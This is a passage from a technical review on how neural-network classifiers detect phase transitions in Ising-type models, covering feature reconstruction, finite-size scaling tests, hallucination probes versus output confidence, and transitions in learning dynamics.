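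Kim and Kim also trained the 50-unit network with values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001. Its accuracy on new square-lattice configurations was about 95% at every setting, but the weights changed greatly. At λ = 0.005, all the weights that contributed to a given hidden unit had the same sign, but exceptions appeared at 0.001. At 0.0005 and below, the sum of the opposite-sign weights tended to be comparable to the unit's total.

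The networks with the clean summing structure located the transition consistently on the square and triangular lattices. At λ = 0.001 the estimates depended strongly on grid size, and below 0.0005 the triangular-lattice estimates became poor. Accuracy on the original task therefore did not predict which networks would work elsewhere. Many of the test configurations came from temperatures far from the transition, where a rough rule is enough to classify them. Extra dependence on individual spins can leave those classifications unchanged but still shift the average score near the critical temperature.

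Changing λ alters more than the summing structure, so this comparison alone shows only that clean sums and successful transfer occur together. The two-unit network is stronger evidence because it still transfers even though it can respond only to the sum.

The formula also suggests that transfer should fail on a three-dimensional cubic lattice, where the typical magnetization at the critical temperature falls as L^(−0.518), much faster than L^(−1/8). A cutoff tuned for two dimensions is too high on large cubes, so the average score passes one half below the true transition temperature. When Kim and Kim ran this test, the crossing temperatures converged smoothly to about 4.4695, roughly 0.9% below the known value of 4.511. The smooth convergence gave no sign of a problem, but the score curves for different sizes no longer crossed at a common point. With the three-dimensional exponent in the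 formula, they did so again, and the estimate was 4.51152(1).

### A single free parameter

Kim and Kim (2020), in *Emergence of a finite-size-scaling function in the supervised learning*, reduced the model again, to a single parameter ε. A grid counts as disordered if |m| is below ε and as ordered otherwise. Carrasquilla and Melko's three-unit toy model also had a single cutoff of this kind, but they did not derive how training would set it.

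With a hard cutoff, minimising the cross-entropy amounts to minimising the number of misclassified grids, provided that a small adjustment keeps the scores away from exactly 0 and 1. The best ε is the value at which a grid with |m| = ε is equally likely to have come from above or below the critical temperature. Near that temperature, the distribution of m has the same shape for every grid size when m is measured in units of L^(−1/8), so the best ε must shrink as L^(−1/8). This derivation includes the variation in m between grids, which the 2018 analysis omitted even though it is large near the transition.

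The average score therefore depends on temperature and size only through the combination (T − T_c)L. At T = T_c this combination is zero for every L, so all the curves meet there. They need not meet at a score of one half, which is only a convenient convention.

The argument requires the training and test systems to have the same critical exponents, or in physicists' terms, to belong to the same universality class. The square and triangular lattices share these exponents, but the cubic lattice does not. To test the argument on a very different system, Kim and Kim derived the scaling of ε from Landau's mean-field theory, which involves no lattice. They then applied the classifier to spins on random graphs with the same exponents. The curves crossed at 3.6595(5), and the exact value is about 3.6599.

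### A classifier with no hidden layer

If the ordered grids are all magnetized in the same direction, even the second hidden unit is unnecessary. In *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model*, Alamino started every simulation with all spins up, so cold grids almost always kept a positive magnetization. Plain logistic regression on the 400 spins of a 20 by 20 grid could then separate the phases.

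The training temperatures ran from 0.05 to 1 and from 4 to 5, which left out the transition and put the middle of the gap at 2.5. Alamino then recorded the temperature at which the average score first dropped below one half, on the square lattice and on three others not used in training.

| Lattice | Known critical temperature | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal | 1.518 | 1.538 ± 0.035 |
| Square | 2.269 | 2.260 ± 0.056 |
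| Triangular | 3.641 | 3.573 ± 0.072 |
| Cubic | 4.511 | 4.311 ± 0.073 |

The two-dimensional estimates agree with the known values to within one standard deviation, but the cubic estimate is nearly three standard deviations too low. The weighted sums of the spins lay almost on a straight line when plotted against magnetization. The bias was about half the largest weighted sum, so the cutoff is near m = 0.5. The magnetization of an infinite square grid passes this value at T = 2.267.

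The hexagonal and cubic lattices had more than 400 sites, so Alamino fed the classifier only 400 spins from each configuration. Any random choice of 400 gave the same results. This is direct evidence that the arrangement of the spins hardly affects the classifier's output, as one would expect if it depends on their average.

When the simulations produced cold grids of both signs, logistic regression could no longer learn the task, but a network with two hidden units could. One unit's cutoff was near +0.5 and the other's was near −0.5. This matches Kim and Kim's symmetry argument, although nobody had set these weights by hand.

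### Reconstructing the decision function

Inspecting weights works when the feature is a plain sum. For less obvious features, Wetzel and Scherzer used a method that relies on the symmetry of the input. As part of this method, they built networks that apply the same small function f to every patch of the input. They then shrank the patches until performance dropped. The smallest patch that still works shows how many neighbouring spins the feature has to involve.

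Symmetry then limits what f can be. With single-spin patches, f depends on one number s, which is +1 or −1. Since s² = 1, any function of s reduces to f₀ + f₁s, and its average over the grid can depend only on the magnetization. With two-spin patches, the only additional term is the product s_i s_j, whose average gives the energy. The last step is to plot the score, taken before squashing, against each candidate. Wetzel and Scherzer did this to identify energy as the feature their two-spin network used, though the network could also have computed the magnetization.

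They also applied the method to SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified analogue of the theory of quarks, where the order parameter is harder to guess. Each link of the four-dimensional lattice carries four numbers. A network given only patches of two neighbouring sites along the time direction did about as well as one given the whole lattice. With single-site patches, the validation loss was 0.95, worse than the 0.69 that comes from assigning both classes equal probability.

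Wetzel and Scherzer then trained a classifier on isolated two-site patches and fitted its unsquashed score with a polynomial of 561 terms. Four terms had coefficients with magnitudes between 7.2 and 7.5, and the next largest were about 0.3. The four large terms form the Polyakov loop, the known order parameter. Rounding their coefficients to a common magnitude and dropping the other terms is a judgement, so they checked it by plotting the full network's score against the Polyakov loop and found a close linear relation.

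A reconstruction of this kind explains the restricted network, but an unrestricted network does not necessarily use the same formula. Dawid and colleagues stress that the learned function can depend strongly on architecture, training procedure and data, so different networks may detect magnetization, energy or a combination of the two.

A classifier that depends only on one feature, such as |m|, may output any increasing or decreasing function of that feature, and the function may have no simple formula. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, therefore treats all functions that encode the same concept as equivalent and searches among them for a readable equation. The search doesn't have to reproduce the network's exact output curve, but it can find only features that its chosen set of equations can express.

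### Standards for a single-feature explanation

These cases suggest three standards that a single-feature explanation should meet:

- **Outputs:** The feature alone reproduces the classifier's scores on individual inputs.
- **Errors:** A classifier that has only the feature makes its mistakes on the same inputs.
- **Failures:** The feature predicts the conditions under which the classifier breaks down.

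Scores averaged at each temperature can't show whether a network relies on magnetization or energy, because either can reproduce an S-shaped curve. In their later paper, Kim and Kim instead plot the 50-unit network's scores against the magnetization of individual grids. After rescaling by L^(1/8), the results for different grid sizes fall on a common curve. The spread of scores at a given magnetization shows how much magnetization leaves unexplained.

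*Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* offers another way to compare candidate features. Suchsland and Wessel varied the temperature that separated the two labels, retrained a small convolutional network each time, and recorded its accuracy. They then repeated the test with a cutoff on a single quantity in place of the network. The network's accuracy closely followed that of a cutoff on energy over the whole temperature range. A cutoff on magnetization did worse when the label boundary was above the critical temperature, where the magnetization changes little. This suggests that the network uses energy, though matching accuracy is weaker evidence than matching individual scores.

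Comparing errors requires a correction for chance. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate agree on whether an input is easy or hard in 90.5% of cases even if their errors are independent, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If the two 95% classifiers coincide on 98% of inputs, then κ = (0.98 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.79. If they coincide on 91%, κ is only 0.05, although 91% sounds impressive.

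Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare image classifiers with people. On line drawings and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks were highly consistent with each other, but their consistency with people was close to zero.

A high κ is necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For example, in the Ising task, a cold grid that happens to look disordered will mislead both a classifier based on energy and one based on magnetization. The most informative inputs are those for which the candidate features predict different labels.

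Suchsland and Wessel tested networks on such inputs. Some simulation methods produce cold grids split into two large bands, one with spins up and one with spins down. The magnetization is close to zero, as in a hot grid, but the energy is still low because neighbouring spins differ only along the boundaries. On a 32 by 32 grid, two straight boundaries raise the energy per site from −2 to −1.875, well below its value of about −1.41 at the transition. A classifier based on magnetization should label these grids hot, while one based on energy should label them cold.

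A network with four hidden units, trained without any split grids, reached 98% accuracy and appeared to rely on magnetization. It misclassified all the cold split grids, which would be expected if it relied on magnetization but not if it relied on energy.

The same data also include a case where a single-feature explanation fails. After Suchsland and Wessel added split grids to the training set, a 16-unit network classified them correctly, and the inputs to its hidden units were no longer clearly related to magnetization except in strongly magnetized grids. The convolutional network now outperformed a cutoff on either magnetization or energy when the label boundary was at a low temperature. It combined information from both, so neither feature alone explained it.

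### Hallucination probes and output confidence

For language models, researchers often lack a known feature to compare with, but they do have simple candidates. For example, probes, which are small classifiers trained on a larger model's internal activations, are commonly used to detect hallucinations, or fluent but false answers. The natural single feature to compare such a probe with is output confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words or word fragments in its answer.

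*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a probe and each model's confidence detected wrong answers in seven models with between 117 million and about 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 trivia questions. The probe was a logistic regression on compressed activations, taken either just before the answer began or at one of the next four positions. Confidence was the product of the generated tokens' probabilities, adjusted for length. The table gives the results, with the probe at its best layer and position.

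| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the largest in the table is 0.101. The smaller gaps are uncertain because the comparison has no error bars and, by a standard approximation, each Pythia-1.4B score has a sampling error of between 0.02 and 0.03. Choosing the best position favours the probe, so the comparison may understate confidence's advantage.

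In the larger models, the probes offered no advantage in ranking finished answers, so confidence is a baseline that any such probe should have to beat. This does not mean that all probes are worse than output-based measures, since Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector called SAPLMA was more accurate than output probabilities.

The choice of output measure also matters. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested probes on medical questions in four models. The probes beat two measures of uncertainty (the entropy of the generated text and the agreement between repeated answers) by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC, but only matched the probability that the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether an answer was correct.

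A similar AUROC also doesn't show that a probe relies on confidence, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. Suppose answers A and B are false and C and D are true. One detector ranks them A, C, B, D from most to least suspicious, and another ranks them B, D, A, C. Each ranks the false answer above the true one in three of the four possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. But the first detector gets B and C in the wrong order, while the second gets A and D in the wrong order.

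Confidence would meet the standard for outputs only if it reproduced the probe's score answer by answer. A further check is to add the probe to confidence. If detection improves, the probe contains information that confidence lacks. Roy and colleagues describe the two signals as partly independent and recommend combining them, but did not do so. Their results are consistent with either a probe that measures a noisy version of confidence or one that detects something else less reliably.

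A probe can also produce a score before the model has written anything, whereas this measure of confidence requires at least part of an answer. This early score performed modestly, with an AUROC of 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B, but it could allow a system to withhold an answer or look something up before answering.

AUROC may not reflect this difference. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms for failures during text generation. A token-cap rule that needed no training had the highest AUROC on two models. On another model, Apertus, the probe that covered the largest share of the warning period had a lower AUROC than that rule and another untrained baseline.

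## Testing whether a threshold is genuine

Even when we know which feature a classifier uses, we still need to test whether the system changes phase where the score passes one half. In *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, Arnold and Schäfer (2022) analyse three common neural-network methods for finding transitions. All three highlight the point where the data change most, which could be a phase transition or a crossover. The usual way to tell the two apart is finite-size scaling, which compares measurements at several system sizes.

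### Why one size is not enough

In the Ising model, the averages at temperature T follow from the partition function, Z = Σ e^(−E/T), which has one term for each configuration. Two neighbouring spins have four configurations, so Z = 2e^(1/T) + 2e^(−1/T). A 30 by 30 grid has 2^900 configurations, but the sum is still finite. Each term is a smooth function of temperature, so Z is smooth too. Z is also positive, so its logarithm, which gives the free energy, has no jumps or kinks. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) concludes that phase transitions are "solely a property of infinite systems".

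The argument needs some assumptions, and *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) acknowledges that its general form is not a rigorous theorem. It holds for the Ising grid because the grid has finitely many spins with two values each. By the same argument, any classifier's average score on a finite grid is a smooth function of temperature, even if the classifier has a hard cutoff.

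An Ising model shows why measurements at a single size cannot identify a phase transition. An 8 by 8 grid with opposite edges joined can be enlarged by building bigger connected grids, such as 16 by 16 and 32 by 32, or by adding separate 8 by 8 copies that don't interact. The connected grids approach a phase transition at T_c ≈ 2.269 as they grow. The separate copies have only a crossover, because any number of them has the same average energy per site as one copy, which varies smoothly with temperature. Both families start from the same 8 by 8 grid, so no measurement at that size can distinguish them.

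### Sharpening with size

The correlation length ξ measures how far the influence of one spin extends. Near a continuous transition in an infinite system, it grows as

ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν),

where the exponent ν is 1 for the two-dimensional Ising model. Correlations on a grid of side L cannot extend further than L, so the averages depart from their infinite-size values once ξ is about as large as L. This rounds off the transition over a temperature range proportional to L^(−1/ν).

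If there is a transition, the rounded region should keep narrowing as the system's linear size L grows. In the two-dimensional Ising model, its width should halve each time L doubles. In a crossover, the width settles at some value above zero. The energy curve of the separate copies doesn't narrow at all.

Passing this test is weak evidence, since averaging over more independent parts can also make a curve steeper. Looking at how the order parameter depends on size at fixed temperatures helps. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (Sandvik, 2011) does this for the average of m², where m is the magnetization. As the size L grows, this average approaches a constant above zero below T_c. Above T_c it falls as L^(−2), as it would for independent regions, and exactly at T_c it falls much more slowly, as L^(−1/4).

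### Curves that cross at one point

Some quantities depend on temperature and size only through the ratio of L to ξ. Near the transition they have the form

Q(T, L) = g[(T − T_c)L^(1/ν)].

The curves for all sizes therefore meet at T = T_c, as Kim and Kim's average scores did. This happens for the ratio ξ/L but not for the average |m|, whose value at T_c falls as size increases.

On small grids, the curves cross slightly away from T_c. In his lectures, Sandvik recommends finding where the curves for pairs of sizes, such as L and 2L, cross, and extrapolating to large L. These crossings usually approach T_c faster than peak positions do. The test fails if the curves do not cross, or if their crossings do not settle at one value as L grows.

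### The Binder cumulant

The most common quantity for a crossing test is the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages over configurations. It depends on the shape of the distribution of m but not on its scale. Well above T_c, a large grid contains many nearly independent regions, so m has a Gaussian distribution around zero. For such a distribution ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², which gives U = 0. Well below T_c, m is close to either m₀ or −m₀ with equal probability. Both ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩² are then m₀⁴, and U = 2/3. Some authors multiply the formula by 3/2 so that the limits are 0 and 1.

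As the Ising grid grows, the curve of U against temperature approaches a step from 2/3 down to 0, and the curves for different sizes cross very close to T_c. For the separate copies, averaging over n independent copies divides the single-copy value of U by n, so U falls with size at every temperature and the curves never cross.

### A susceptibility peak that keeps growing

The susceptibility is the response of the magnetization to a weak magnetic field. For a grid of N spins, it can be calculated from fluctuations:

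χ = (N/T)(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²).

The average of N independent spins has a variance proportional to 1/N. χ multiplies this variance by N, so it stays constant as N grows unless increasingly large regions fluctuate together. At a continuous transition, the peak of χ grows as L^(γ/ν), where γ is another critical exponent. For the two-dimensional Ising model, γ/ν is 7/4, so the peak grows by a factor of about 3.4 when L doubles. In a crossover, the peak levels off as L increases.

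This test established that ordinary matter has no phase transition between its hot state of free quarks and gluons and its cold state of protons and neutrons, at least at equal densities of matter and antimatter. *Lattice QCD* (2014) compares simulations at the same three volumes. The peak grows in proportion to the volume in a theory with only gluons, as at a discontinuous transition, but doesn't grow when the theory includes quarks of realistic mass. According to *QCD Thermodynamics* (2007), researchers repeated the comparison after extrapolating the lattice spacing to zero because a coarse lattice can change the nature of a transition.

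Growth over a few system sizes can be hard to interpret. *The QCD phase diagram for three-flavor Möbius domain-wall fermions* (2026) reports a peak that kept rising across lattices 24, 36 and 48 sites wide, but only as the width to the power 0.39. At that rate, doubling the width raises the peak by about 31%, whereas a discontinuous transition would multiply it by 8 and the expected continuous one by 3.9. The researchers called the growth puzzling. A curve that levels off exponentially also fitted reasonably well, and they concluded that a crossover was most likely. With only three sizes, they had to use a separately measured particle mass to set how fast the curve levels off.

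A fair comparison between a phase transition and a crossover gives both explanations the same flexibility. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits a power law for the transition and a levelling-off curve for the crossover, each with two free parameters. Rejecting that one levelling-off curve still does not rule out every possible crossover.

### Data collapse

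The most demanding test uses whole curves. Near a continuous transition, the order parameter should follow

m = L^(−β/ν) F[(T − T_c)L^(1/ν)],

where m stands for the average |m|, and β is the exponent for how the magnetization vanishes at T_c, 1/8 in the two-dimensional Ising model. Plotting m·L^(β/ν) against (T − T_c)L^(1/ν) should put the data for every size on the same curve, F. A similar formula applies to the susceptibility.

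Sandvik's lectures fit the Ising susceptibility for system sizes L from 64 to 512 without assuming the exponents. The fit gave a critical temperature T_c = 2.26921 ± 0.00002 and exponents ν = 0.9985 ± 0.0011 and γ = 1.750 ± 0.002, all very close to the exact values. Adding data from L = 32 put T_c about three error bars too high and made the fit worse, because the formula is exact only for large systems.

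A collapse is less convincing when the exponents can take any value. The separate copies, for example, collapse perfectly if ν can be infinite. Their typical magnetization is 1/L times a function of temperature, which fits the formula with β/ν = 1 and 1/ν = 0. The temperature axis is then not rescaled, so the curves do not sharpen as L grows.

A very large fitted ν is therefore a warning. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) uses the number of training examples in place of L and the cross-entropy loss in place of m. One of its power-law fits gives ν = 8.1 ± 0.7, so ten times as much data stretches the horizontal axis by only a third. A large ν can also mean that the power law is the wrong form. The same study tries a formula for Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transitions, where the correlation length grows exponentially instead of as a power.

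### A transition and a crossover at three sizes

The table compares the connected grids with the separate copies at T_c. The numbers are illustrative, calculated from the scaling rules rather than simulated, and omit small corrections. N⟨m²⟩ replaces the susceptibility to keep the arithmetic simple. All rows except the cumulant are relative to the 8 by 8 grid.

| Quantity | System | L = 8 | L = 16 | L = 32 |
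|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the rounded region | Connected | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| | Separate copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Binder cumulant U | Connected | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | Separate copies | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Fluctuations, N⟨m²⟩ | Connected | 1 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| | Separate copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical magnetization × L^(1/8) | Connected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Separate copies | 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

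Here the difference is obvious at the second size because the copies are only 8 sites wide. If each copy were 1,000 sites wide, simulations up to L = 500 would pass every test even though the system has no transition. Finite-size scaling can rule out a crossover only if the crossover's correlation length is small enough to show up at the sizes studied.

### Continuous and first-order transitions

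The formulas so far describe continuous transitions, where the order parameter falls to zero without a jump and the correlation length becomes infinite. At a first-order transition, such as the boiling of water, the order parameter jumps and the correlation length stays finite. The susceptibility peak grows as L^d, where d is the number of dimensions, and the shift in the transition temperature shrinks as L^(−d).

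The most direct evidence for a first-order transition is coexistence. Near the transition temperature, some configurations are clearly ordered and others disordered, with few in between, so the distribution of |m| has two separate peaks. At a continuous transition, a single peak moves gradually. *Scaling behaviors at quantum and classical first-order transitions* (2023) uses a two-peaked distribution to predict how finite systems behave. The variance between two fixed peaks does not shrink with system size, and χ multiplies that variance by N, which produces the L^d growth.

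Coexistence also makes the Binder cumulant negative. Suppose ordered configurations have |m| = 0.5, while disordered ones are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. If 1% of configurations are ordered, they contribute half of ⟨m²⟩ but nearly all of ⟨m⁴⟩, and U is about −7.7. On a two-dimensional grid twice as wide, the disordered spread halves and the lowest value of U is about −33. The dip deepens roughly as L^d.

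A negative dip does not by itself confirm a first-order transition. *Hilbert Space Fragmentation and Ashkin-Teller Criticality in Fluctuation Coupled Ising Models* (2019) points out that the dip must grow as L^d to confirm one. *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) found a slightly negative dip in a quantum magnet, but it began to level off at about L = 28. The distribution of the order parameter had a single peak, so the researchers judged the transition almost certainly continuous.

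Experts can disagree about the order of a transition even in a simple model. One example is an Ising model in which diagonal neighbours prefer opposite spins, so the grid forms stripes at low temperature. The ratio g is the strength of this diagonal interaction divided by the strength of the ordinary interaction between adjacent spins.

- Kalz, Honecker and Moliner (2011), in *Analysis of the phase transition for the Ising model*, found two clear peaks in the distribution of energies and concluded that the transition was weakly first-order for g between 0.5 and about 1.
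- Sandvik's lectures described the growing negative dip at g = 0.70 as an "unambiguous" sign of a first-order transition.
- Jin, Sen and Sandvik (2011), in *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model*, then found double peaks and negative dips in a related model whose transition is rigorously known to be continuous. They moved the boundary between first-order and continuous transitions to g = 0.67 ± 0.01, which makes the transition at 0.70 continuous.
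- Gangat (2023), in *Weak first-order phase transitions in the frustrated square lattice*, used a method that works directly on an infinite grid and found strong evidence that the transition is first-order for every finite g above 0.5.

A weak first-order transition has a very large but finite correlation length, so it looks continuous until the grid is much larger than that length. The jump in its order parameter need not be small. Gangat notes that one standard model has a jump of about 0.49 but appears continuous in some simulations.

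### When the measured quantity is a classifier's output

Theory predicts how magnetization changes with system size, but no such theory exists for a neural network's output. Théveniaut and Alet (2019) emphasise this in *Neural network setups for a precise detection of the many-body localization transition*, a study of quantum spin chains, where strong disorder can prevent the spins from reaching thermal equilibrium. They point out that the output might behave like an order parameter, a Binder cumulant or a combination of the two, and these scale differently.

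The researchers trained networks with 32 hidden units to separate weakly disordered chains from strongly disordered ones. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. The output curves for different chain lengths did not cross, so the researchers extrapolated the disorder strength at which half the samples counted as localised. Training on one length at a time gave a critical disorder of about 3.2 and a ν of about 0.22. Conventional methods give a critical disorder of about 3.7. A theoretical argument requires ν to be at least 2, although conventional estimates of 0.8 to 1 also violate that bound.

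When networks were trained on several lengths at once, the estimated critical disorder rose with the disorder strength of the localised training examples. It was 4.17 for strength 8, 4.93 for strength 10 and 5.74 for strength 12, with error bars of at most 0.21. All three strengths are normally considered well inside the localised phase, so the choice should not have mattered.

Training also matters in the Ising model. Kim and Kim's average scores met at T_c because retraining lowered the cutoff on |m| at the right rate as the grid grew. If a classifier instead used a hard cutoff of 0.5 at every size, its score on an infinite grid would jump at T ≈ 2.267, where the magnetization passes 0.5 but the magnet has no singularity. The output can therefore jump where the system changes smoothly. Averaging many independent pieces of evidence can produce steepening and crossings even in systems with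 no transition.

The fluctuation tests need similar care. According to *Deep learning of phase transitions with minimal examples* (2025), the mean output is "sometimes thought of" as an effective order parameter, and one can define a susceptibility for it by analogy. If nearly every output is close to 0 or 1, the variance is about 0.25 at the point where the outputs are evenly split, regardless of system size. Multiplying by N then gives a peak that grows as L^d, as at a first-order transition, whatever the system is.

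The Binder cumulant U can mislead in the same way, because its limits of 0 and 2/3 apply to a quantity that is symmetric around zero, and a score between 0 and 1 is not. If a tenth of the outputs are 1 and the rest are close to 0, U is about −2.3. If all the outputs are nearly equal, U is close to 2/3, whether they are near 0.99 or near 0.01. U can therefore dip below zero during a sweep from one phase to the other even if the phases never coexist.

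Classifier outputs can still be useful for finite-size scaling. *A machine-learning study of phase transitions in Ising, Blume-Capel, and Ising-metamagnet models* (2025) combined them with scaling theory to obtain critical exponents and study a first-order transition. *Machine-learning extraction of size-dependent temperature scales in the 2D XY model* (2026) tracked the crossing point of a classifier's output in a magnet whose spins can point in any direction in a plane. The crossing moved slowly to lower temperatures as the lattice grew, consistent with BKT theory. In both studies, the researchers knew from existing theory what scaling to expect. Without such a theory, it is safer to use the classifier to find a candidate threshold, then test that threshold with a quantity measured directly on the system.

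### What counts as size

For a classifier of magnets, the size variable L is the size of the grid, and the number of hidden units can stay fixed. Choosing a size variable is harder when a neural network is itself the system under study. The variable has to enlarge the system without changing what kind of system it is or what the control parameter means.

In a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and retrieves them from partial or noisy versions, the number of neurons can be changed while the control parameter stays fixed. The control parameter is the load, the number of patterns per neuron. A network of 1,000 neurons with 100 patterns has a load of 0.1, so a network of 2,000 neurons needs 200 patterns to keep the same load. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) studied a related type of network and found that retrieval falls more steeply with load as the number of neurons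 grows, and that the Binder curves cross near a critical load.

Similarly, *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) uses the size of a weight matrix, with its aspect ratio and the relative amount of data as separate parameters. The control parameter is the training step size, and the Binder curves cross at a critical value.

Width is a less suitable size variable when nothing else changes in proportion. Widening an ordinary network on a fixed dataset gives it more weights per training example, so a sharper curve might reflect greater capacity instead of an approaching transition. Bi and colleagues object to width, depth and parameter count because changing them changes the class of model. In their grokking study, the task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by p. They keep the network fixed and use p as the size variable,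 enlarging the task as p increases. They acknowledge that if p became large enough, the fixed network's capacity could become the bottleneck.

*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes a scaling formula based on parameter count for language models from different developers, including Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. These models also differ in architecture and training data, so a trend across them could not be attributed to size alone.

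The source of the fluctuations also matters. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate a susceptibility from differences between 30 training runs, each with its own initial weights and data split. They describe it as a proxy because the physical formula assumes thermal variation rather than variation between runs.

A power law can appear even when the size variable is a poor one. Carroll, Carlson and Kenyon (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Image Denoising via Sparsely Coding Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the number of neurons in a network that removes noise from images. They found that the fraction of active neurons that gave the lowest error followed a power law in network size, and concluded that the network has a continuous phase transition. But the exponent γ for the lowest error was 0.0099 ± 0.0095, about one error bar from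 zero. Their scaling formula has the lowest error vary as network size to the power −γ/ν, so with their ν of 1.32, doubling the network would change the error by only about 0.5%. The power law for the best fraction may help in tuning larger networks, but the error shows no clear sign of the singular growth or decay expected at a transition.

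## Thresholds in how networks learn

Many claims of a phase transition in a neural network start from a performance curve that stays nearly flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. Even the simplest network with a hidden layer produces such a curve without any critical value.

### A sudden rise with no critical value

Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and the result by a second weight, w₂. Its output depends only on the product a = w₁w₂, which measures how strongly the network has learned the feature. If the correct strength is s and the inputs have unit variance, the loss is ½(s − a)², apart from a constant. Gradient flow then changes each weight at a rate equal to the error, s − a, times the other weight. If the two weights start out equal,

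da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, obtain the same equation in other time units for each feature of a linear network with one hidden layer. The solution is an S-curve:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)],

where a₀ is the starting strength. At first a is tiny, and because its growth rate is proportional to a itself, little seems to happen. Later the shrinking error brings the growth to a halt.

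With s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the strength reaches half its final value at t ≈ 3.45, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 units of time. With a₀ = 0.000001, the strength takes twice as long to reach half its final value (t ≈ 6.91), but the rise still takes about 2.2. The timing of the rise therefore depends on the initial weights, and the curve is smooth everywhere.

The choice of time axis can make this rise look like a sharpening transition. The rise takes 64% of the time to half height in the first case and 32% in the second, so the second curve looks twice as steep on that scale. A random starting direction overlaps less with the correct one when the input has more dimensions. Larger systems can therefore start rising later and look sharper on a rescaled time axis, although the rise itself takes just as long.

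Several features produce a staircase. A second feature with s = 0.5 and the same start reaches half height at 6.21, well after the first. A network with no hidden layer has no plateau because its equation is da/dt = s − a, so the strength grows fastest at the beginning.

### A penalty that creates a threshold

A small change to the same network produces a real critical value. Adding an L2 penalty, (β/2)(w₁² + w₂²), to the loss changes the equation to

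da/dt = 2a(s − β − a).

The final strength is s − β if the penalty β is below s, and zero otherwise, so its graph against β has a kink at β = s. Training also becomes very slow near that value, which physicists call critical slowing down. Exactly at β = s, the strength falls as 1/(2t) instead of exponentially.

The rule that finite systems have no phase transitions applies to averages over many configurations at a temperature above zero, so it does not rule out a kink in a network with two weights. Training without noise picks out the single best setting of the weights, and the minimum of a smooth function can have a kink as β varies. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) makes the connection by letting the temperature go to zero. This limit of vanishing noise takes the place of the infinite size that the Ising model needs.

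Ziyin and Ueda define the order of a transition using the minimum loss as a function of the penalty. The transition is first-order if the function's first derivative jumps, and second-order if the first derivative is continuous but the second jumps. They prove that the order depends on depth in linear networks. The table shows the case s = 1, calculated from the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues.

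| Hidden layers | Critical penalty | Strength just below it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | No transition |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.50 | First |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.67 | First |

The number of hidden layers affects whether learning can begin gradually. Suppose every layer has the same small weight σ. The penalty grows as σ², while the benefit of learning grows as σ² with one hidden layer but only as σ³ with two. With one hidden layer, the strength can grow gradually from zero once the benefit's coefficient exceeds the penalty's. With two, the penalty always exceeds the benefit when σ is small enough, so the best solution has to jump from no learning to a lot.

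The jump also depends on the network's history. With two hidden layers, the learned solution stops being the best one at a penalty of 0.397 but remains a local minimum until 0.472. If a researcher slowly raises the penalty on a trained network, the network keeps the feature until 0.472. A network whose weights start near zero can stay there at any positive penalty unless noise pushes it out. Locating the threshold by training could therefore give different values for different initial weights.

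In simulations of linear networks, Ziyin and Ueda found no transition without a hidden layer, a continuous one near 0.45 with one hidden layer, and a jump near 0.15 with two. With one hidden layer, the threshold equals the size of the average product of input and label, regardless of the number of weights. They report the same kinds of transition in nonlinear networks of the same depths.

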